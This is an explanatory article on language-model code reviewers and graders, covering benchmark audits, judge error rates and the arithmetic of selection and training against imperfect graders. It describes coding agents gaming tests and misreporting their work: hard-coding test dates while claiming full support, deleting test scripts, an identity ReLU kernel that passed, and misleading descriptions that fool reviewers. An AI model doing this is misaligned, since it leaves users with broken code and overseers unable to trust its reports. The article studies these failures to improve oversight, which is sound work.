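# Language-model graders and code reviewers, and how coding agents game them

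## How a language model reviews a patch, and why tests alone do not settle it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes to software with little supervision. Each change it proposes is a patch, a set of lines to add to a program's code and lines to remove from it. On most projects a patch arrives as a pull request, which is a request to accept, or "merge", the change, with a title and a written description. Other programmers used to judge whether a patch was good with the help of automated tests, and now a language model often does part of that work. A model that reads a patch and approves it, rejects it or comments on it is called a reviewer, or a grader when its verdict is used as a score.

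The volume of code is one reason for the change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a reviewer in March 2026. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and described customers whose pull requests were often skimmed rather than read closely. A model doesn't get tired of reading, but it can be wrong about code. Much of what it reads is the agent's own account of the work, so it can approve a patch because the agent described it well.

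### Checking a patch with tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, shows how patches are usually tested. Each task comes from a real issue (a written bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second set, the regression tests, passes before and after a proper fix, so a failure there shows that the patch broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. A check that runs the code like this is called execution-based. An execution-free check relies only on reading the patch, the text around it, or the record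 of the agent's work.

An invented example shows what tests can miss. A booking program has a function that reads dates such as 2026-03-14 and crashes on any other format. A user opens an issue: customers write 14/03/2026, day first, and the program should accept that. The project's tests try two such dates, 14/03/2026 and 25/12/2025, and a regression test confirms that 2026-03-14 still works. In this project the agent can read the tests. It submits the following:

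```python
def parse_date(text):
    if text == "14/03/2026":
        return date(2026, 3, 14)
    if text == "25/12/2025":
        return date(2025, 12, 25)
    return date.fromisoformat(text)   # the old behaviour
```

All three tests pass, but the program still crashes on 15/03/2026 and every other day-first date. In the description, the agent writes that the function now supports day-first dates and that the full test suite passes. Only the second claim is true, and the test results don't reveal that the first is false. If the agent's score depends on passing tests, this is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

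Anyone who reads those few lines will see the trick, which is a good reason to review patches as well as test them. But suppose the agent writes a real parser that treats the first number as the day only if it is larger than 12, and otherwise as the month. The parser gets both test dates right. It turns 03/04/2026, which the customer meant as 3 April, into 4 March, and there is no crash to alert anyone. The patch looks like ordinary code, and the error could be an honest mistake.

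### Bad patches that pass, good patches that fail

Researchers in automated program repair, a field older than coding agents, call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. A plausible patch may still be incorrect. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a finite set of tests samples only part of the behaviour that the software's users need.

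More thorough testing finds more coding-agent patches that pass a benchmark's tests but are wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for fairness. The patches came from the 30 top-ranked agents. The researchers had a language model write tests for lines of code that the old tests never reached. They also had it write subtly broken versions of the correct fix, and added a test for each broken version that still passed. About one patch in five (2,184) failed the strengthened tests, and the leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

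One of their cases closely resembles the date parser. Django, a web framework, sends a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must hold text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they fail when the password is a number.

Perhaps a careful developer should have foreseen a numeric password from that issue, but new tests bring assumptions of their own, so one in five is an estimate. Wu and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to quirks of the reference fix. PatchDiff, another audit in their review, was less conclusive. Of 77 passing patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from the reference, its inspectors judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

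In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write deliberately wrong patches for 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 14 of them, at least one wrong patch passed the tests. Across 134 public submissions, agents also scored about 14 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on the other 35, after an adjustment for human ratings of difficulty. This is consistent with agents' own wrong patches passing where tests are weak. But all 14 tasks come from two projects and the difficulty ratings are coarse, so some of the gap may have another cause.

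Tests also reject good patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found material flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced one particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task on Pylint, a code checker, import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the description. One task on the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

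The 59.4% rate covers only audited tasks, which a strong model kept failing. Broken tests would be more common among those tasks, so the rate can't be applied to the 362 tasks outside the audit. The audit does show that at least 16% of the whole benchmark, or about 82 tasks, is flawed.

A later estimate for the whole benchmark is higher. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models as judges. Both read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged if both concluded that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. On a set of tasks with known answers, the pair had caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In one flagged task, the issue describes a date-selection widget that crashes on enormous numbers, but a fix passes the test only if the widget returns exactly the string "0-0-0".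 Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Some of those patches may still be bad, because loosening a test can also let in bad patches. When they forced the same model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

The problem persisted in a newer benchmark. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists both overly strict tests and tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers picked thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

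An agent can also pass the tests because it had access to the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that Django had introduced in a particular release and that the task did not mention. Some models passed SWE-bench Pro tasks by copying solutions from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

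### What maintainers would merge

In practice, a patch has to satisfy the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches. METR did not tell them where any patch came from. Five models wrote the patches, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

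The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure to correct for noise in the maintainers' decisions. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

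Some of the rejections in that half were for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, but others were for code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions, so the figure is not the share of passing patches that malfunction. The agents also worked under harder conditions than they would in daily work, because each had one attempt and could not respond to comments the way a human contributor normally can. METR does not take the result as a limit on what agents can do, and models have improved a good deal since.

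METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, an assumption that fits poorly with the audits. In a small check of 31 such patches on 27 issues, the maintainers found a valid patch on just one issue, fewer than Aggarwal and Hu would suggest. The check's small size and non-random sample may explain some of the difference. The maintainers' standard may explain more of it, since a maintainer might still reject a patch that fixes the bug but fails an over-strict test. METR's finding about patches that pass the tests does not depend on this assumption.

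### What a reviewer reads

A program collects the patch, adds instructions and perhaps a checklist, and sends everything to a language model, which returns comments along with a verdict or a score. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an early attempt with a rough prompt that produced vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialised reviewers on a patch, covering security, performance, documentation and other areas. A coordinating model removes duplicate findings, rates their severity and posts a single comment.

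A reviewer may be given only the patch, without anything elsewhere that the changed lines depend on. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives the example of a web panel that requests fresh data every time it redraws. A planning document in the repository requires the panel to store the data instead, because the service behind it allows only 50 requests a second. A reviewer that sees only the patch could not know about this requirement.

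A team can add the pull request's description so the reviewer knows what the patch is for. It can also supply the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, commands and command output. For the date parser, the trajectory might show the agent opening the test file and copying out the two dates. It would also include the agent's own long commentary on how well the work was going.

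Accompanying text is everything the agent writes about its patch: the description, summary, code comments, printed messages and visible reasoning. A reviewer that sees only the patch still reads some of this text, because code comments are part of the patch. For example, the agent might describe the two special cases in the date parser as a fast path for common inputs in a comment above them.

### What the verdict decides

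A reviewer's verdict on a patch can count toward a benchmark score. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells coding agents, scores patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* lists style, test quality and keeping to the scope of the task among the criteria, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a grading rubric, written by maintainers, that is used alongside hidden tests. Unit tests cannot apply most of such a rubric, so a person or a model has to read the patch. If that reviewer wrongly approves a patch, the published score will be too high.

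A grader can also rank several patches that an agent has written for the same issue, with only the top-ranked patch going forward. Wu and colleagues observe that a larger pool gives the grader more chances to find a valid fix, but also more chances to encounter a patch that exploits its blind spots. Many systems rank patches by both reading them and running tests.

In training, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt. The score serves as a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rajan points out that if a test accepts a patch that does not solve the problem, training rewards the policy for the wrong behaviour. The same applies when the grader is a model that reads the patch.

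Lastly, a reviewer's verdict can determine whether a patch is merged. Cloudflare's system approves clean patches and blocks those with serious problems. Anthropic's reviewer of March 2026 only commented and left approval to people, but on 23 November Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which can approve changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the team keeps a file of rules stating which changes the model may approve and which need a person. With GitHub's automatic merging switched on, a change can become part of the product without a person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). A team can also end up with this arrangement by accident, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number that a project requires.

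Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode that only observes, and ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes its warning that the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. On the company's Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team later reversed fell by over 40%. These numbers are encouraging, but the reversal rate leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and the model's review was one of several checks. In July the programmer Simon Willison reported that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand.

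These uses differ in whether the verdict affects what the agent produces next. Marking a benchmark once does not change the agent. Choosing among candidates keeps the patches the grader rates highest, and training changes the policy so that it produces more of them. Gating is more like marking, unless the agent revises its patch in response to the reviewer's comments, in which case the reviewer helps shape the patch. Claude Ship includes a component that revises patches this way.

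### Three routes to a wrong approval

The simplest measure of a reviewer is its false approval rate, the share of bad patches it accepts. This differs from the one-in-five figure from Yu and colleagues, which is the share of accepted patches that turned out to be bad. A false approval can happen in three ways, and the rate alone does not distinguish them.

The reviewer may misjudge the code even when nothing misleads it. For example, it may read the parser that guesses day or month from the size of the first number, find nothing odd, and approve it. Rajan found a real case while repairing weak tests. One model wrote new tests to block known wrong patches, and a second model judged whether each test would work. The judge declared 10 of 11 tasks repaired, but when Rajan ran eight of the tests it had approved, six failed on the correct solution. One asserted that a Django function decodes HTML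 symbols, when the function encodes them. The judge had not been given a misleading summary. It had worked out what each test would check if it ran properly, but missed that the test would not run properly.

In other cases, the agent's false or incomplete summary misleads a reviewer that would have caught the fault from the code alone. In its description of the date parser, the agent claims support for all day-first dates, and a reviewer that accepts this claim may check the special cases less closely. An incomplete summary can have the same effect even if every statement in it is true, as "All tests pass" is for the date parser.

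The remaining route is training or selection. If a lab rewards a policy whenever a grader approves its pull request, and the grader is slightly more lenient towards patches with thorough-sounding descriptions, those patches earn more reward regardless of code quality, and the policy comes to write more such descriptions. Choosing among candidates can have a similar effect without training. If ten patches are equally bad and one has a description the grader favours, that patch gets selected. The summary that reaches the reviewer is then no longer a typical sample of what the agent writes, because the process has already filtered it for approval.

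None of these routes requires the agent to intend to deceive. A reviewer can misjudge a parser without any misleading text. An agent can write a false summary because it misread its own test output, or because it described the change it intended rather than the one it made. Reward and selection favour text that wins approval, whether or not anything inside the model represents the reviewer. Deliberate deception is also possible, but a record of wrong approvals would not reveal it.

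Experiments can test whether the accompanying text misled a reviewer by showing the reviewer the same bad patch with and without that text. If the reviewer approves the patch only when the text is included, the text made the difference. To find out whether training or selection is responsible for the misleading text, researchers have to compare what an agent writes before and after that training or selection, on patches of equal quality.

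## What simple arithmetic predicts about a reviewer that makes mistakes

A team that merges every patch its reviewer approves needs to know how many of those patches are bad. The false approval rate alone is not enough to calculate this, as an example with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong. The reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones (54) and 20% of the wrong ones (8), so 8 of its 62 approvals are wrong, or 13%. The agent then writes more persuasive descriptions without changing any code, and the reviewer approves 50% of the wrong patches (20) and the same 54 correct ones. Now 20 of its 74 approvals are wrong, or 27%, about double the earlier share.

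The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how difficult the work is. If only 10 of the 100 patches are correct, the original reviewer, with no persuasive text, approves 9 correct patches and 18 wrong ones. Two-thirds of its approvals are wrong, even though its error rates haven't changed.

Trying again until the reviewer approves something helps only up to a point, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out exactly where that point lies. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct, *t* the share of correct patches that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of wrong ones. An attempt turns out correct and wins approval with probability *a* = *tp*. It wins approval, rightly or wrongly, with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the agent makes *N* independent attempts and the system submits one of the approved patches at random, the submitted patch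 is correct with probability

(*a* / *s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the reviewer approves at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of approvals that are correct, so the success rate can't exceed it, however many attempts are made. With the numbers from the example, the success rate is 54% after one attempt and 85% after four, and it never exceeds 87%. With the persuasive descriptions, that limit drops to 73%.

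*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already made a similar point about unit tests. An agent solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and a patch that passes the tests on one of the harder remaining tasks is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts is zero if a wrong patch does enough damage.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the team also runs tests, which pass all 60 correct patches and 12 (30%) of the wrong ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes, the reviewer approves 20% of those 12, or 2.4 on average. Wrong patches then fall to about 4% of approvals (2.4 out of 56.4).

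But the agent can write "all tests pass" in its description, which is true for these 12 patches. A reviewer that treats this as proof of correctness might approve 80% of them. About 15% of its approvals (9.6 of 63.6) would then be wrong.

| Checks | Correct patches approved | Wrong patches approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| Reviewer alone, persuasive text | 54 | 20 | 27% |
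| Tests alone | 60 | 12 | 17% |
| Tests and reviewer, independent errors | 54 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Tests and reviewer that trusts "all tests pass" | 54 | 9.6 | 15% |

The trusting reviewer barely improves on the tests alone, and it rejects six good patches. A reviewer's benefit depends on how many of the wrong patches that passed the tests it also accepts. A reviewer that accepts 20% of them removes four-fifths, one that accepts 80% removes one-fifth, and one that accepts all of them adds nothing. A second check helps in proportion to how independent its errors are of the first check's errors.

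*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a real benchmark checker that relied on a claim in this way. It graded a diagnostic figure that the submitted program reported, instead of recomputing it from the program's output. When the researchers copied one submission and renamed a single output field without changing the calculations, the copy passed every check, including three labelled "exact".

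Checks that make different mistakes can do better together. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, had an agent write 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. Choosing among the patches with generated tests solved 43.7% of the issues, choosing with a model that read the agent's trajectories solved 42.8%, and combining the two methods solved 51%.

Another option is to ask several language models and count their votes, but their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on picking the better of two answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5.

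More accurate judges overlapped more in their errors. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, their three votes carry as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent votes. That figure doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which was 93%.

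*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more between models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge and found that both kinds made mistakes in the same places.

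Whether more votes help depends on the material. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. On those problems, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the share accepted by a quarter. None of these voting experiments involved patches to a large codebase, so code reviewers' mistakes could overlap more or less than these judges' mistakes did.

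### Why the top score favours overrated patches

So far the reviewer has only said yes or no. When a grader scores several patches and the system keeps the highest, a further problem appears. Write the score of patch *i* as

score*ᵢ* = quality*ᵢ* + error*ᵢ*

and suppose that the errors average zero, so the grader is neither lenient nor harsh overall. A patch can reach the top by being good or by having a large positive error, and the winner usually has some of both. Its error is therefore positive on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased.

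If four patches all deserve 6 out of 10, and a grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will average 7.03. With sixteen such patches, it will average 7.77. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the constants for this calculation. The chosen patch still deserves a 6 in both cases, so the twelve extra attempts raise the average top score without improving the patch.

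Selecting the highest-scoring patch improves quality when the patches differ in quality. If quality varies as much as the errors do, the highest of sixteen scores is about 2.5 points above average, and half of that lead comes from better quality. In general, the share that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Random errors of this kind reduce the benefit of selection but don't reverse it.

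Hu and Tang tested the theory on language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the measured gains from rewrites accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 percentage points on average, close to the 9.0 the theory predicted. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. In one setting, the measured gains were 12.9 points too high, compared with a predicted 7.0.

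Picking the patch with the highest score can be worse than picking any approved patch at random when the reviewer greatly overrates some wrong patches. Suppose the 100 patches in the running example are all attempts at one issue, and the reviewer now gives scores. Fourteen patches get the top score: ten correct ones and four wrong ones with unusually confident descriptions. A system that picks at random from these 14 will choose a wrong patch 29% of the time, compared with 13% if it picked at random from all the approved patches.

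Iyengar proved that as the number of candidates grows, success depends only on how accurate the grader is at the very top of its scale, which can be better or worse than its overall accuracy. On the mathematics problems, picking the answer that a combination of graders scored highest was correct 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for picking among answers that judges had accepted. On the science questions, picking the highest-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge call.

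### Errors that a policy can learn

Training exploits a grader's errors more than selection does, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the grader overrates. Researchers had studied this before anyone trained coding agents at scale. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that a policy can hack a stand-in reward that isn't equivalent to the intended one. In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation, in which a learned reward keeps rising after real performance has stopped improving. Researchers have since studied which grader errors cause these problems.

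*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if the only property of the answer that can affect the chance of a mistake is whether the answer is right or wrong. A systematic error depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

In the running example, suppose approval earns a reward of 1 and the reviewer's errors are random. A correct patch earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, however the agent describes it. The agent can raise its average reward only by writing more correct patches. The noise shrinks the advantage of a correct patch from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning, but training still favors correct patches.

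Now suppose a second reviewer approves every wrong patch that comes with a long test report and rejects every other wrong patch. If a fifth of the wrong patches have such a report before training, its measured false approval rate is 20%, the same as the first reviewer's. But a wrong patch with a long report earns the full reward every time, so the policy learns to attach long reports, and the false approval rate rises towards 100%.

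In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on arithmetic problems, where they knew every right answer and could deliberately add faults to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed training but hardly changed the final result. When the checker accepted any wrong answer that was numerically close, its false approval rate reached nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. After that, almost every attempt earned the reward, and the model stopped improving.

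The worst case was a checker that accepted any answer containing the name of a certain programming language. The model learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker (Gupta and Joshi). Accuracy can collapse like this even when the checker's initial error rate is very low, because the damage depends on how often the model already produces the text that triggers the error and how much reward that text adds.

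These were small models on an artificial task, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar contrast in coding. Simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

Random errors can do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, and random errors can also lower final accuracy by slowing training on a fixed budget. Some systematic errors, meanwhile, are ones a policy can't exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines faults that were already in a deployed test suite rather than planted by researchers. According to the survey, such leaky tests inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on fresh problems, and the false passes did not grow over 800 steps.

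### If checking is easier than producing

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's code reviewer, gives a good reason to expect a strong reviewer to win anyway. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed checks. For example, one date outside the hard-coded date parser's list is enough to expose it. A strong reviewer would also make a large difference. In the running example, if a reviewer approved only 5% of wrong patches, 2 of its 56 approvals would be wrong, a little under 4%. That is slightly better than the weaker reviewer did with independent tests.

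The argument is stronger for rejecting patches than for approving them, because a single input can prove a patch wrong but not right. It also depends on premises that may not hold.

A reviewer needs to see the evidence. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. A reviewer that sees only the patch and the line "all tests pass" can't check whether the tests passed, let alone whether they were any good.

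A reviewer also needs a large enough budget. When Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's budget, it found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of what the agent had spent writing the code. As the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The known bugs were ones that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so the experiment could not count bugs that both reviewers missed.

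A reviewer strong enough for one agent may be too weak for a more capable one. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models passed a fixed set of tests more often, with pass rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Graders that give scores have an advantage, because resetting the pass mark for each model removed the effect in a comparison of 19 of them on mathematics problems.

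Finally, the reviewer must not share the author's blind spots, which may be the hardest premise to satisfy. In OpenAI's system, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If it wrote a date parser that guesses the day and month from the size of a number, it may well accept that guess when reviewing, and a bigger budget won't necessarily fix this. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this problem by counting how often a comment leads the author to change the code. This happened for 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on human ones. They consider these rates similar but acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists. A bug that author and reviewer both overlook produces no comment, so it would not lower either figure.

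## Tests of reviewers on fixed sets of agents' work

The calculations so far used invented error rates. To measure real ones, researchers need to show a reviewer work they already know is bad, without revealing that it is. Several groups have built collections of such work. In all of them, the agents had finished their work before the reviewer saw any of it.

### Contest problems and whole repositories

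*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a setting that made cheating easy. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a solution file to fill in, most of the test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. The agent could read and edit all of these files, so it could copy answers into its solution or change the script.

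The researchers looked for cheating in three ways. They held back up to ten test cases per problem and ran the finished solution on them. A program checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. A language model read the problem and the solution file and classified the solution as a hack, a legitimate attempt or a "heuristic", meaning a shortcut that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem. A person then examined the work these methods flagged.

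The language models did best. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, over an honest solution with an adjustable parameter, and had no known misses. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors. The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several right answers. GPT-5 had two false alarms and two misses on these, but it was often debatable what counted as a hack.

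The held-out tests added little. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest solutions that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, including the held-out ones. A few hacks failed even the visible tests because the agent had copied in only some of the answers. A researcher who looked only at passing solutions would have missed them. The check for edited files mostly caught Google's Gemini CLI deleting the test script after its solution had passed.

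The lack of known misses is only limited evidence that a judge catches hacks reliably. The paper's hacking rates imply that Codex and Claude Code, the agents whose work the researchers used to compare the judges, produced only four hacks on the 145 sound problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four one time in 16. People also checked only a sample of the work that no method had flagged, so a hack that fooled every judge and passed the hidden tests would probably have counted as legitimate. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that there were many such hacks.

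The judge also had an easy task in one respect, because it read a single file and a self-contained problem, and saw nothing the agent had written about its work except code comments.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, compared small tasks from programming contests with larger ones from SWE-bench Verified. They altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions, in one problem by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any submission that passed had broken the instructions. Submissions could therefore be labelled without anyone inspecting the code.

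The researchers collected 193 passing attempts on the contest problems and 2,371 on the repository tasks, and had language models look for cheating in the transcripts. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the contest problems. On the repository tasks, which are the kind of work coding agents do every day, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%, which gives Opus 4 a false approval rate of 35–43%.

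Some of the misses involved an explanation from the agent. One task asked for a change to Django's code for connecting to MySQL databases, which used outdated names for two settings. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority over its replacement when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it would keep older configurations working. Claude Opus 4, as judge, accepted the justification. The code did support both names, but the task asked for the opposite priority. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

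Gabor and colleagues object that many of the "cheats" in this benchmark are corrections to wrong tests, which a developer might welcome. A judge that passes such an edit may have detected it and classified it as acceptable. If agents edited tests more often on the repository tasks, this could explain part of the gap.

Larger tasks don't always lead to more misses. Across all 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other work. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's figures for more complex tasks, which show the same miss rate and 4.6% false alarms. Both miss rates are based on few hacks, though, while Zhong and colleagues had thousands. The judges Zhong and colleagues used date from May 2025, so their exact percentages are out of date. Their comparison between small and large tasks is more useful, since the same judges reviewed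 both.

### When two judges agree

Labels are expensive, so researchers often have two language models judge the same work and report how often they agree. Two audits from 2026 show that this agreement rate can hide a lot.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Language models wrote the kernels to replace standard operations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and scored well if these ran faster than PyTorch's versions. One operation, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a version that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the same dimensions as the test data. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with a measured speedup of 374 times.

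The researchers added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. After that, 453 kernels still passed and ran faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the code of all 453.

| | GPT-5.5 flagged it | GPT-5.5 did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it** | 6 | 8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not** | 34 | 405 |

The researchers examined the six kernels that both judges had flagged and found that four were hacks. In one of the four, Kimi K2.6 had mismatched the rows and columns of a large table. The final result was an average over about a billion entries, and because the inputs were random, the wrong average was almost equal to the right one. All four sets of hidden tests missed the error, but both judges found it by reading the code.

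The other two kernels were legitimate. Each had a fixed-length loop that matched the benchmark's stated dimensions, which is a normal way to make GPU code fast. Both judges had objected to the code because it would fail on other dimensions, but the benchmark didn't require it to handle those.

The judges gave the same verdict on 411 of the 453 kernels, or 91%. But each of them passed nearly everything, so they would have agreed on about 89% even if they had flagged kernels at random, at the same rates. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

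kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two judges it comes to about 0.18.

Acting only on the flags that both judges raised would also have let real faults through. According to the paper, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra whose results fell within the tests' tolerance. The 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged were mostly arguable cases, such as the handling of invalid numbers. The paper reports no manual review of the 405 kernels that both judges passed, so the audit can't give a false approval rate.

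Agreement between graders was much higher in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Agents built models to predict one column of a data table and tried to raise a public test score. Each dataset contained a shortcut that worked on the public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the training data held near-copies of the test rows, so an agent could look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs, using the submitted code, the record of the agent's work and the scores on the hidden data. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

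In another of the tasks, the column to predict consisted of coin flips, so an honest agent would have reported that there was nothing to find. The judges' agreement fell to a kappa of 0.52 on this task because they differed on how high a score could be and still be due to luck. GPT-5.4 labeled 21% of these runs as reward hacking, and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 12%.

The researchers also had people label 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Excluding the unclear runs left 25, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them (76%). The researchers had deliberately picked difficult runs, so this figure is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy in general.

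Measured against the human labels, the two judges made six errors each, and they shared five of them. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 runs, including the five they both got wrong. A team that trusted every verdict on which they agreed would have kept those five errors.

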